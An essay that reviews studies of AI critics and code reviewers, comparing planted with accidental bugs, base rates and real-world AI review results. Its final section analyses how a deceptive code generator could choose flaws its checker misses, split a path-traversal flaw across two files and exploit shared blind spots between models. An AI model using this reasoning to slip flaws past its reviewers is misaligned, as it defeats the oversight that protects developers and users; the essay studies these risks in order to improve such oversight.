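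The "real" faults in these studies were also selected. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had labelled as bug fixes and kept 357, after discarding those they could not compile, reproduce with a test or separate from unrelated changes. Their method excluded any fault that nobody had found or that no test could reproduce.

Artificial faults can be harder to find than real ones. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Andrews and colleagues in which faults planted by hand were much harder to detect than real faults. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues' contractors planted by hand were also harder to find than the available real ones.

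### Planted bugs near the beaten path

Automatically planted flaws can instead be easier to find than accidental ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Fuzzers are tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. On the 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 or more publicly reported accidental bugs.

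The zero makes the difference look larger than it is. Most of the reported bugs corrupt the computer's memory without necessarily causing a crash, and the researchers had not switched on the tool that would have exposed them. Seventeen were in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic, and could occur only with command-line options that the experiment did not use, so no fuzzer could have found them.

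But the researchers also found a difference in where the bugs were. The planting software has to confirm that an input can trigger each bug, so it runs the program on an example input and plants bugs along the route the program takes. In the three programs that contained reported bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. By contrast, reaching either of the two reported bugs that fuzzers could have detected in `file`, a program that identifies file types, meant passing through at least two functions outside that easily reached code.

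Many of the planted bugs also had a giveaway, because they caused a crash when part of the input matched a particular number written in the program. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs without hints and 655 when given a list of the numbers in each program. The improvement came mainly from guessing those numbers, so the higher score alone would overstate AFL's ability to find bugs. McAleese and colleagues checked their planted bugs for recognisable edits to try to rule out a similar weakness.

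The reported bugs were themselves unusual, because years of continuous fuzzing had probably removed most of the bugs in `file` that were easy to trigger. CriticGPT's detected bugs were skewed in the opposite direction, since raters had picked out the ones that were easy to notice. Whether planted flaws look hard or easy therefore depends heavily on which accidental flaws the researcher compares them with.

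Bundt and colleagues still recommended using planted bugs, because collecting real ones with known causes is slow and because their tests revealed strengths and weaknesses of different fuzzers. They wanted bug-planting software to place bugs further from easily reached code paths and make the conditions that trigger them more complicated.

### Errors written by language models

Language models can plant errors that are less mechanical than a swapped operator, and they can target the weaknesses of a particular checker. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured which statements in a piece of code least influenced a model's internal representation of it, then used a language model to introduce bugs by changing only those statements. Bug detectors missed these bugs more often than bugs from two other automatic methods,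 with a miss rate up to 40.53% higher. A code-repair model fixed 28% of them, compared with 36% and 49% of the bugs from the other two methods.

The researchers did not claim that their bugs would be harder for ordinary software tests to catch, which run the code and don't depend on a model's representation of it. Difficulty depends on the checker as well as the flaw. A low catch rate might therefore mean that the critic is weak or that the planter knew its weak points.

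*FindTheFlaws*, the collection by Recchia and colleagues, contains both planted and accidental errors, most of them written by versions of GPT-4. The errors arose differently in each of its five parts.

| Part | Subject | How the errors arose |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 put an error into a correct solution, and the researchers reviewed and revised the result |
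| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong answer, and experts revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtler |
| Python650 | Programming-contest problems | GPT-4 put a subtle bug into a correct program written by a person |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | GPT-4 made its own mistakes while trying to answer |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to a two-choice question, and experts marked the faulty sentences |

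The errors in Modified TheoremQA, GPQA Diamond Plus and Python650 are planted, and those in Adversarial MedQA are accidental. CELS falls in between because the researchers told the models to argue for a wrong answer half the time, which almost guarantees some bad reasoning, but didn't choose particular errors in advance. Experts read the arguments afterwards and recorded what was wrong with each sentence, so the record omits any error they overlooked.

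The researchers also filtered the accidental errors. They chose the medical questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them. For the faulty half of Python650, they kept only programs that failed the contest's tests and whose bugs GPT-4 then missed. This filter is stricter than the one for CriticGPT's planted bugs, which a critic had to miss only once in three attempts.

Planting a convincing error can also mean changing the question. The experts working on GPQA Diamond Plus had to write arguments that would mislead a non-expert with a search engine. The researchers changed the answer choices in 19 cases, most often because the experts could not otherwise write a good enough deceptive argument. These questions may therefore be better suited to deception than questions people ordinarily ask.

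In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested whether eight models could identify the recorded error. The best model succeeded on 87% of the flawed solutions in Modified TheoremQA, 80% in Adversarial MedQA and 69% in GPQA Diamond Plus. The errors that experts had made subtler were the hardest to identify, and the accidental ones fell in the middle.

These scores don't isolate the effect of an error's origin, because the subject matter also differs and some answer keys are more debatable than others. Even with both the correct and the flawed solution in front of it, OpenAI's o3 model named a different first error from the recorded one in about 21% of the GPQA cases and 10% of the TheoremQA cases. A cleaner experiment would collect a model's accidental errors on one set of questions, plant errors in its correct answers to questions from the same set, and give both kinds to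 the same checker.

Such an experiment should also control for whether a flaw leads to a wrong conclusion. For Python650, models also had to find faults in written arguments about whether a program worked. The best model identified the experts' objection 77% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 40% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning was faulty. Some of this drop comes from ambiguity, since experts often disagreed about the second kind of argument. But a wrong conclusion is also a clue that something earlier went wrong. Nearly all the planted errors in *FindTheFlaws* lead to a wrong final answer, whereas an answer with accidental errors in everyday work can still reach the right conclusion.

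### From artificial bugs to real repositories

A bug detector that works on artificial bugs can fail on real code because real bugs are different, or because most real code has no bugs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) separates these two causes. Earlier detectors had scored above 90% on artificial bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct on real software projects.

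He and colleagues trained a small model to find variable misuse, which means using one variable where another belongs, such as multiplying a rectangle's width by itself instead of by its height. Half of its training examples contained an artificial bug. They then tested it in three stages:

1. On new artificial bugs, mixed equally with correct code, the model was almost perfect.
2. The researchers replaced the artificial bugs with real ones from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Precision fell by only 7%, but the catch rate fell by 56%.
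3. They added a large amount of correct code, to match its share in real projects. Precision fell to 3%.

The new bugs therefore accounted for the lower catch rate, and the extra correct code for nearly all the false alarms.

The researchers added a second phase of training with 626 real bugs and about 119,000 correct functions. The published rates imply that, on a test with 336 real bugs, a detector trained only on artificial bugs found 119 of them and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct functions. After both phases, the detector found fewer bugs, 46, but wrongly flagged only about 25 correct functions, so a developer could read everything it flagged.

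For another type of bug, the use of a wrong operator (such as "less than" in place of "greater than"), the catch rate fell less, from 49% to 44%, while precision rose from 10% to 52%.

Real bugs and realistic proportions both improved the detector's results. When the researchers used artificial bugs in the second phase, but kept them as rare as real ones, the detector for variable misuse had a precision of 36% and a catch rate of 6%. With real bugs, it had a precision of 65% and a catch rate of 14%. Combining all the examples in a single phase gave a precision of only 6%, probably because about 147,000 artificial bugs outnumbered the 626 real ones.

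These detectors were tiny compared with current language models, and each looked for a single type of bug. Yang and colleagues' test of AI reviewers showed that catch rates on real bugs have since improved a great deal. But when flaws are rare, even a larger model can raise more false alarms than real catches, because most of what it checks has no flaw.

### When flaws are rare

Suppose that a share *p* of all items are flawed. A checker flags a share *c* of the flawed items and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

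*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this to 10,000 items and a checker that catches 80% of flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

| Flawed items | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one in 2) | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 1,000 (one in 10) | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 100 (one in 100) | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 5 (one in 2,000) | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

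The checker is equally good in every row. An experimenter who planted a flaw in half the items would correctly report that 89% of its flags were right, but if a developer used it where one item in a hundred is flawed, only about 7% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right in that setting, the checker would have to wrongly flag only 0.8% of sound items instead of 10%.

The material reviewed in planted-flaw experiments usually contains far more flaws than ordinary work. Every program in Tufano and colleagues' study contained at least one planted issue. About half the solutions in Modified TheoremQA, GPQA Diamond Plus and Python650 are flawed.

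The share of flawed items in ordinary work depends on what the checker is reading. He and colleagues cite an estimate of about one buggy program in 2,000 for the simple bugs they studied in open-source code, which developers have usually already reviewed. Fresh answers from a language model contain many more errors. Even when one rater had called ChatGPT answers "flawless", a second rater substantially marked down 6% of them. If 6% of items were flawed, about a third of the flags from the checker in the table would be correct.

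Rarity can also make people less likely to notice a flaw. In visual search experiments, including searches for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they tend to give up sooner on each image.

Results from the medical part of *FindTheFlaws* hint that expectations also affect how people check AI answers. Clinicians judged the first 149 of GPT-4's answers without knowing that the researchers had picked questions it often got wrong. Before judging the other 170, they learned that it got only about 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who worked on the whole set, agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the earlier questions and 57.6% of the later ones. That clinician's agreement with the official answers rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The nine clinicians who shared the work of giving second opinions showed no such change. Recchia and colleagues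 did not assign the warning at random, so practice or easier questions could also explain the first clinician's improvement.

Raters in a planted-flaw experiment usually know that their job is to find errors, and they soon learn that nearly every piece of work contains one. Reviewers who expect most work to be sound may search less carefully and catch fewer flaws than the unaided raters in these experiments. An AI critic would then help them more, but when most work is sound, they would also have to read many more false alarms for each real flaw.

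## AI reviewers on accidental bugs in real code

An AI reviewer can catch every planted bug in a test and still be of doubtful use on real code. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a review tool built at the telecoms company from small open models of 2023, such as Llama 2. The tool found the bugs the researchers had planted in all 15 of their code samples, although they described these bugs as relatively easy. Experienced developers also commented on the tool's reviews of ten pieces of Ericsson's own code. Six of their comments were positive, 8 were neutral and 10 were negative, with complaints that some reviews were irrelevant or completely wrong.

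Those models are long out of date, and much stronger ones now review real code every day. Evidence of how they do on accidental bugs comes from records of how developers respond to their comments and from tests on bugs that people found and fixed.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checked every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

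CriticGPT reviewed one short program at a time. A change to real software may edit a few lines in each of several files, and whether it is correct can depend on files it doesn't touch. Most earlier reviewers were given only the diff (the added and removed lines) and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can open any file in the project's repository and run code to check for suspected bugs.

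Reading the rest of the repository can expose false alarms as well as bugs. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, whose Copilot tool also reviews code. One AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. A second, which checks the other reviewers' findings, could see in a separate file that the app already handled missing products.

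OpenAI asked experienced engineers to judge AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. In contrast, changing CriticGPT's length setting had reduced either missed problems or false alarms only by increasing the other.

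Some false alarms may come from the way people ask for a review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix, which is roughly what a code reviewer does. These were mostly older models working on textbook-sized programs, so the error rates are a poor guide to current reviewers. But because the instructions affected the results, it makes sense to measure false alarms separately for each set of instructions.

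### When a comment is worth showing

Even with better context, Trębacz and colleagues chose to give up some of the catch rate for higher precision. Their formula for the value of a comment also gives the lowest probability of being correct at which a comment is worth showing:

P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F).

Here S is the time a correct comment saves, V is the time it takes to check a comment, and F is the further time a false alarm wastes. Suppose again that checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20.

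| Possible problem | Time saved if the comment is correct | Lowest probability worth showing |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a note to other developers | 5 minutes | Never worth showing |
| Confusing function name | 30 minutes | 60% |
| Ordinary bug | 1 hour | 37.5% |
| Security hole | 10 hours | 5% |

A reviewer that followed this rule would mention a possible security hole even if it was probably wrong, but would not mention a typo it was sure of, because reading the comment would take more time than the typo could waste. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a personal research notebook.

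A low catch rate can therefore result from a design choice. About 34 of the 48 issues that Tufano and colleagues planted concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and a reviewer tuned for OpenAI's purposes might deliberately not report many of them. It would score badly on that test without being worse at spotting serious bugs.

### What developers do with the comments

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of the reactions people left on its comments were positive. Neither figure measures the reviewer's precision. An author may postpone fixing a real problem, or make a needless edit because that is quicker than checking whether the comment is right.

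Independent studies of open-source projects differ widely on how often developers resolve or accept AI reviewers' comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, followed 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers in 341 projects. People marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's as resolved. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of CodeRabbit's reviews and rejected 56.3%. They rejected 35.8% of its reports of functional defects as invalid.

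The two studies covered different tools and counted different outcomes. CodeRabbit's 36.4% covers reviews that led to a code change or a new entry in the project's list of things to fix. In the other study, "resolved" means that somebody closed the discussion, whether or not they fixed anything. Helpful comments can also be left unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments, and in 114 of them developers had accepted the comment but hadn't closed the discussion. In 112 others the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 the comment was wrong.

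A code change after a comment doesn't prove that the author fixed the problem either. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less, and a reviewer who notices that it accepts −3. The author first reformats the line, which doesn't change what the function does. A later edit makes the function reject negative numbers, including the reviewer's example, but it still accepts zero. In artificial histories of small Python programs, a rule that treated a comment as settled once its line had changed was wrong in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the problem remained, but nobody knows how often this happens in real projects.

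Records of comments also contain nothing about bugs the reviewer never mentioned. GitHub publishes estimates of the share of issues its reviewers catch. According to Pogorelec, these are 57% for the cheapest version of Copilot's reviewer, which costs 19 cents per review, and 67% for the most thorough, which combines eight AI reviewers and costs about $8. GitHub tested the cheapest version and a middle one on 1.4 million changes. But there is no full list of the bugs in those changes, so any such percentage depends on how GitHub estimated the total.

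### Reviewing code from the same model

Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer might miss the kinds of mistakes the generator makes. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this in two ways.

Trębacz and colleagues first compared how often the reviewer's comments led to code changes. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The reviewer may have been wrong more often about Codex's code, but people may also be less willing to rework code they didn't write, or may give Codex different sorts of tasks. The researchers acknowledge this kind of bias and conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. That is a reasonable reading of the comments the reviewer made, but the comparison gives little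 evidence about the bugs it missed, which is where any blind spot it shares with Codex would show up.

The second test measured the share of known problems in OpenAI's own code that a new AI reviewer caught. An earlier AI reviewer had pointed out these problems, and people had confirmed them. The test varied how much reasoning the new reviewer could do before answering. Even with a small fraction of the computation that the generator had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. Its catch rate was lower on code written by the model, and fell faster there as it was allowed less reasoning.

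One explanation is that bugs in model-written code take more reasoning to find. If so, a company that saves money by limiting its AI reviewer's reasoning will see the largest drop in catch rate on model-written code, which is becoming the most common kind. However, an earlier AI reviewer had already caught every bug in this test. The test therefore excluded bugs that both reviewers tend to miss, so the true catch rate on either kind of code could be much lower.

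### Testing reviewers on bugs that people fixed

Yang and colleagues used the history of software projects to build a collection of bugs that doesn't depend on an AI reviewer having found them. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two huge private repositories at one large company. Half of the open-source bugs come from each of two sources:

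- **Bugs found before merging.** A human reviewer pointed out the bug, and the author fixed it before merging the change, which means adding it to the project's shared code.
- **Bugs found after merging.** Somebody reported the bug later and a developer fixed it. The researchers looked up which earlier change had last touched the faulty lines, then used an AI model to check that this change had really introduced the bug.

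The AI reviewer gets the project as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted, and isn't told that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity. Three AI models then vote on whether any of the top five describes the known bug. The researchers checked 40 of the collected bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

The best reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, caught 71.9% of the open-source bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

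Part of this improvement comes from making more comments per review. Opus 4.6 made a little over two, and Opus 5 made about six. If only the top comment counts, the published results work out to 36% for Opus 4.6 and 42% for Opus 5, a gain of 6 percentage points instead of 24. Opus 5's extra comments found real bugs, but the benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show how many useless comments a developer would have to read to find those bugs.

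Since July, GitHub has tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on a benchmark of 219 changes, with a budget of $3 per review. Pogorelec reports that the two models together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup using one model. The bugs and scoring differed from those behind the earlier results, so these lower figures don't mean that the newer models are worse.

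### Why it matters when people found the bug

Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the code, but only 64.2% of those they found afterwards. All ten models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on the bugs found after merging, by 15 to 23 percentage points.

| AI reviewer | Bugs found before merging | Bugs found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
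| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

People noticed the bugs in the middle column by reading the change. The bugs in the right-hand column got into the shared code, usually because whoever checked the change missed them. The AI reviewers tended to do worse on the bugs that people had missed, which are the ones people most need help finding.

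A benchmark made only from human review comments would have shown Opus 5 catching about 80% of bugs, but its rate on bugs that reviewers missed was about 15 percentage points lower. This is direct evidence that any test built on errors people noticed can overstate how many bugs an AI reviewer catches. The detected bugs used to test CriticGPT were all errors of this kind.

Some of the gap may have other causes. People often discover a bug after merging because the program fails in use, and such a failure can depend on code or data that the change doesn't show. A human reviewer's comment is more likely to concern something visible in the change.

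Benchmarks made from project histories include only bugs that somebody found, whether before or after merging, so they can't measure a reviewer's catch rate on undiscovered bugs. If the same changes contain another 1,000 bugs that nobody has discovered, and Opus 5 would catch 40% of them, its catch rate on all 2,000 would be 56%, not 71.9%. The 40% is a guess, and it could be too low, since some bugs stay hidden only because hardly anyone uses the part of the program they are in.

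### Private code and misleading descriptions

The four strongest models did much worse on the company's private code than on open-source code, with catch rates up to 25.5% lower. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. The odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high if it was visible, so a reviewer that caught half of the other bugs would catch about 72% of the visible ones.

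Yet Yang and colleagues calculate that visibility accounts for only 20% of the drop. They suggest that the private code also requires more specialist knowledge. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects during training, including later versions with the bugs fixed, which would inflate the results on public code. The private code can't have this problem, so its lower catch rates may be the better guide for a company considering such a reviewer.

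Most of the bugs that the AI reviewers missed were in files they had opened. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps, though running it could help. For example, in a project for downloading online videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on some of them and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages.

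In other cases, the text around the code misled the models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, both the description of the change and a comment in the code stated what the code was supposed to do. The code didn't do it, but every model approved the faulty condition. The experiment with CriticGPT would have been less likely to reveal this weakness, because McAleese and colleagues removed the explanations around ChatGPT's programs before contractors planted the bugs.

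People and AI reviewers also tended to notice different things. People were relatively better at catching code that would be hard to maintain and relatively worse at catching severe bugs. This is encouraging for teams that use both, but all of these catch rates are for the AI reviewer working alone. No developer in the study worked from an AI review, and anchoring on one could keep a real team below the combined total of 82.1%.

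### Relying on a clean review

OpenAI warns that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues had already begun to see people at the company rely on the reviewer this way.

Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a serious bug, and an AI reviewer catches 14 of those 20 but also comments on 16 of the 80 sound changes. Of the 70 changes left without a comment, six contain a serious bug. The chance of a serious bug is therefore about one in 12 for a change that passes review, down from one in five before review. This is useful information, but if developers stop reading changes that pass, all six bugs go into the product.

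OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which suggests that the AI reviewer has done more good than harm so far. But better code generators could also have caused the drop, and the count excludes bugs that no one has noticed.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

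Human reviewers are also commenting less on each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. By June 2026, the number of human comments per line of reviewed code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. People kept reviewing about 80% of the non-AI changes but commented less on them. They may be leaving the search for bugs to AI reviewers, or the code may need fewer comments. They may also have too much to read. Half of the engineers in Kerner's report said each developer was submitting at least 25% more changes than before they adopted AI tools.

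## Why a deceptive generator might choose different flaws

The developers whose bugs Yang and colleagues collected were presumably not trying to get them past an AI reviewer, but a deceptive generator would be. It could look for the flaws that its checker is worst at catching, so a catch rate measured on flaws from another source might be far too optimistic.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose that planted flaws fall into several types. Let p(f) be the share of the flaws that belong to type f, and r(f) the checker's catch rate on that type. The overall catch rate is the sum over all types:

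Σ p(f) × r(f).

Here is an invented example with three types.

| Type of flaw | Share of planted flaws, p(f) | Catch rate, r(f) | p(f) × r(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Mishandled unusual input | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Unsafe interaction between two files | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The checker catches 70% of the planted flaws. But a generator that has access to the catch rates and can use any of the three flaw types will write only unsafe interactions, and the checker will catch 10% of them.

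An experimenter could easily overlook the weakness. A test with 100 planted flaws would include only ten unsafe interactions. If the checker caught one of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate on that type would run from about 0.3% to 45%. An experimenter who had never thought of unsafe interactions would measure only the 77% catch rate on the other two types.

Each type's catch rate is itself an average. A checker that catches 60% of mishandled inputs may catch nearly every bug involving an empty list but hardly any involving time zones, so a generator can also choose the flaws within a type that the checker is most likely to miss.

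On the other hand, the flaw has to serve the generator's purpose. If only a wrong calculation would do, the checker will catch it 90% of the time, which is better than the average. A generator might also accept a higher risk for a larger gain. If a flaw is worth B to the generator when the checker misses it, and costs it C when the checker catches it, the expected value is

(1 − r) × B − r × C.

Suppose a security hole is worth 10 and is caught 60% of the time, while a slight bias in some test results is worth 1 and is caught 10% of the time.

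| Cost of getting caught, C | Value of the security hole | Value of the biased results | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Security hole |
| 8 | −0.8 | 0.1 | Biased results |
| 20 | −8.0 | −1.1 | Neither |

The lowest catch rate isn't always the one that matters. When being caught has mild consequences, the generator picks the flaw that the checker catches more often, because it gains so much when the checker misses that flaw.

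### Does the generator know what the checker misses?

The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT could run a critic and see which bugs it missed. A generator in ordinary use may not have access to its critic, but an AI agent that can start a fresh copy of the model behind its critic could run much the same test.

Current coding agents are not good at judging finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, derived from the histories of 140 real projects. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but on average only 51% of the chains, in which each request started from the code the agent had left behind, including any mistakes. They submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Models asked whether a finished piece of code was correct,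 without being told who had written it, were right 53% of the time.

A model that can hardly tell working code from broken code will probably struggle to predict which faults a reviewer will notice. But a generator that breaks its code deliberately knows where the fault is, so its task is easier than the reviewer's. A reviewer that is right 53% of the time also offers little protection, even against a generator that chooses its flaws badly.

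Training can also shift a generator toward flaws the checker misses, even if the generator doesn't know which ones those are. Suppose a model starts with the mix of flaws in the first table, and each round of training makes it produce each type in proportion to how many flaws of that type got past the checker. Out of the first 100 flaws, the checker misses 30: 5 wrong calculations, 16 mishandled inputs and 9 unsafe interactions. In a new set with those proportions, the checker catches 50%, and after another round it catches 34%. The catch rate falls in this example even though the model has no intention to deceive and the checker gets no worse at catching any type of flaw.

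Saunders and colleagues also worried that if a model can write good answers but can't always explain what is wrong with worse ones, its critiques will give raters no reason to mark the worse answers down, and training will not discourage those answers. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that OpenAI's coding model is learning to avoid its own checks, but acknowledge that there is no clean, direct way to measure this.

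### Flaws that a contractor would be unlikely to plant

OpenAI's contractors did not know every library that the programs used. Agents that complete 95% of single requests from real projects can use far more technical knowledge, though being good at writing code does not necessarily make them good at hiding faults in it.

A generator also has more freedom, because it writes the whole answer instead of making one change to somebody else's. It can write the surrounding code, the comments and the description of the change to suit the flaw. The misleading comment and description in the Selenium change fooled every AI reviewer, even though the author had probably just made a mistake.

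A deceptive generator could spread a flaw over several places. For example, a program might be meant to keep users inside one folder. One function rejects any file path containing "..", which means "go up a folder". Another function, in a different file, later decodes the path and turns "%2e%2e" into "..". Each function looks reasonable, and the vulnerability exists only because the check comes before the decoding. No single line is obviously at fault, which could make the flaw difficult to handle for a critic like CriticGPT that attaches its comments to quotations.

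Other flaws may be hard to put into words, so a planter who must write a reference description cannot use them. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumes somebody can explain the flaws. As an analogy, they noted that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would find it hard to say why a certain photo of a cat does not show a dog.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), which proposes a way to test models on questions that people can barely follow, contains a partial remedy. A critic that can't find a specific error may instead make an "obscurity claim", an objection that nobody could verify the answer with reasonable effort. The critic has to point to the gaps, such as an undefined symbol or a major step without a justification. This would make it harder for a generator to hide a flaw in an answer that nobody can follow. It wouldn't help with the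 two functions above, which are easy to read, and critics might also object to many honest answers just for being terse.

### Shared blind spots

If the critic is the same model as the generator, the generator may be able to find the critic's blind spots by looking for its own. How useful this is depends on whether the critic's misses are random or systematic.

If the 10% catch rate on unsafe interactions means that the critic has a 10% chance of catching any such flaw each time it reads the code, ten independent reviews will catch about 65% of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it means that the critic always catches the same tenth of the flaws and always misses the rest, ten reviews will still catch only 10%, and a generator that can identify the flaws the critic misses can get every one of them through.

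Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. When Opus 4.6 reviewed the material twice, separately, both reviews found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found, so the model's misses were partly random. The overlap between Opus 4.6 and models from other companies was lower, at 37% to 46%. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus 4.6.

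Two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so this result may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a benefit of using a different model as the critic. Song also had no original model output for the Opus 4.6 reviews, so could not verify those records.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives a clearer warning against choosing a critic only because it is a different model. One model wrote each program, a model then reviewed and revised it, and tests checked whether the program worked before and after the revision.

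| Model that wrote the program | Model that reviewed it | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed the same number of Opus 4.7's failures as Opus 4.7 did, and it broke many more working programs. It should have fixed more if shared blind spots were the main difficulty. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than its independence, at least for accidental bugs.

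Models from different companies also share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

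Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models using a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so high agreement between good models is to be expected. In its simplest form, the measure is

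(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. The full version also accounts for how likely each model is to choose each wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. A critic with this bias would accept more of the errors it would make itself.

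These models are old, and choosing the same wrong answer in a quiz differs from missing the same bug. Cuadron and Gupta's results are more recent and concern code. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed 16% of the 280 chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If the agents had failed independently, we would expect less than one chain of each kind. Some chains are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even if the models had no deeper similarity. Still, the stronger agents mostly succeeded on the requests that the weaker ones did, plus some others, so adding a weaker critic from another company might reveal little that a strong one had missed.

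### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

A rater can act on a flaw only if the critic explains it. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked whether models could recognise flaws that they did not mention in their critiques.

The researchers had a model write two answers to each question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. To measure detection, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. To measure explanation, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the problem was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious problem. If detection picks better answers than the critiques do, the model seems to detect flaws that its critiques don't mention.

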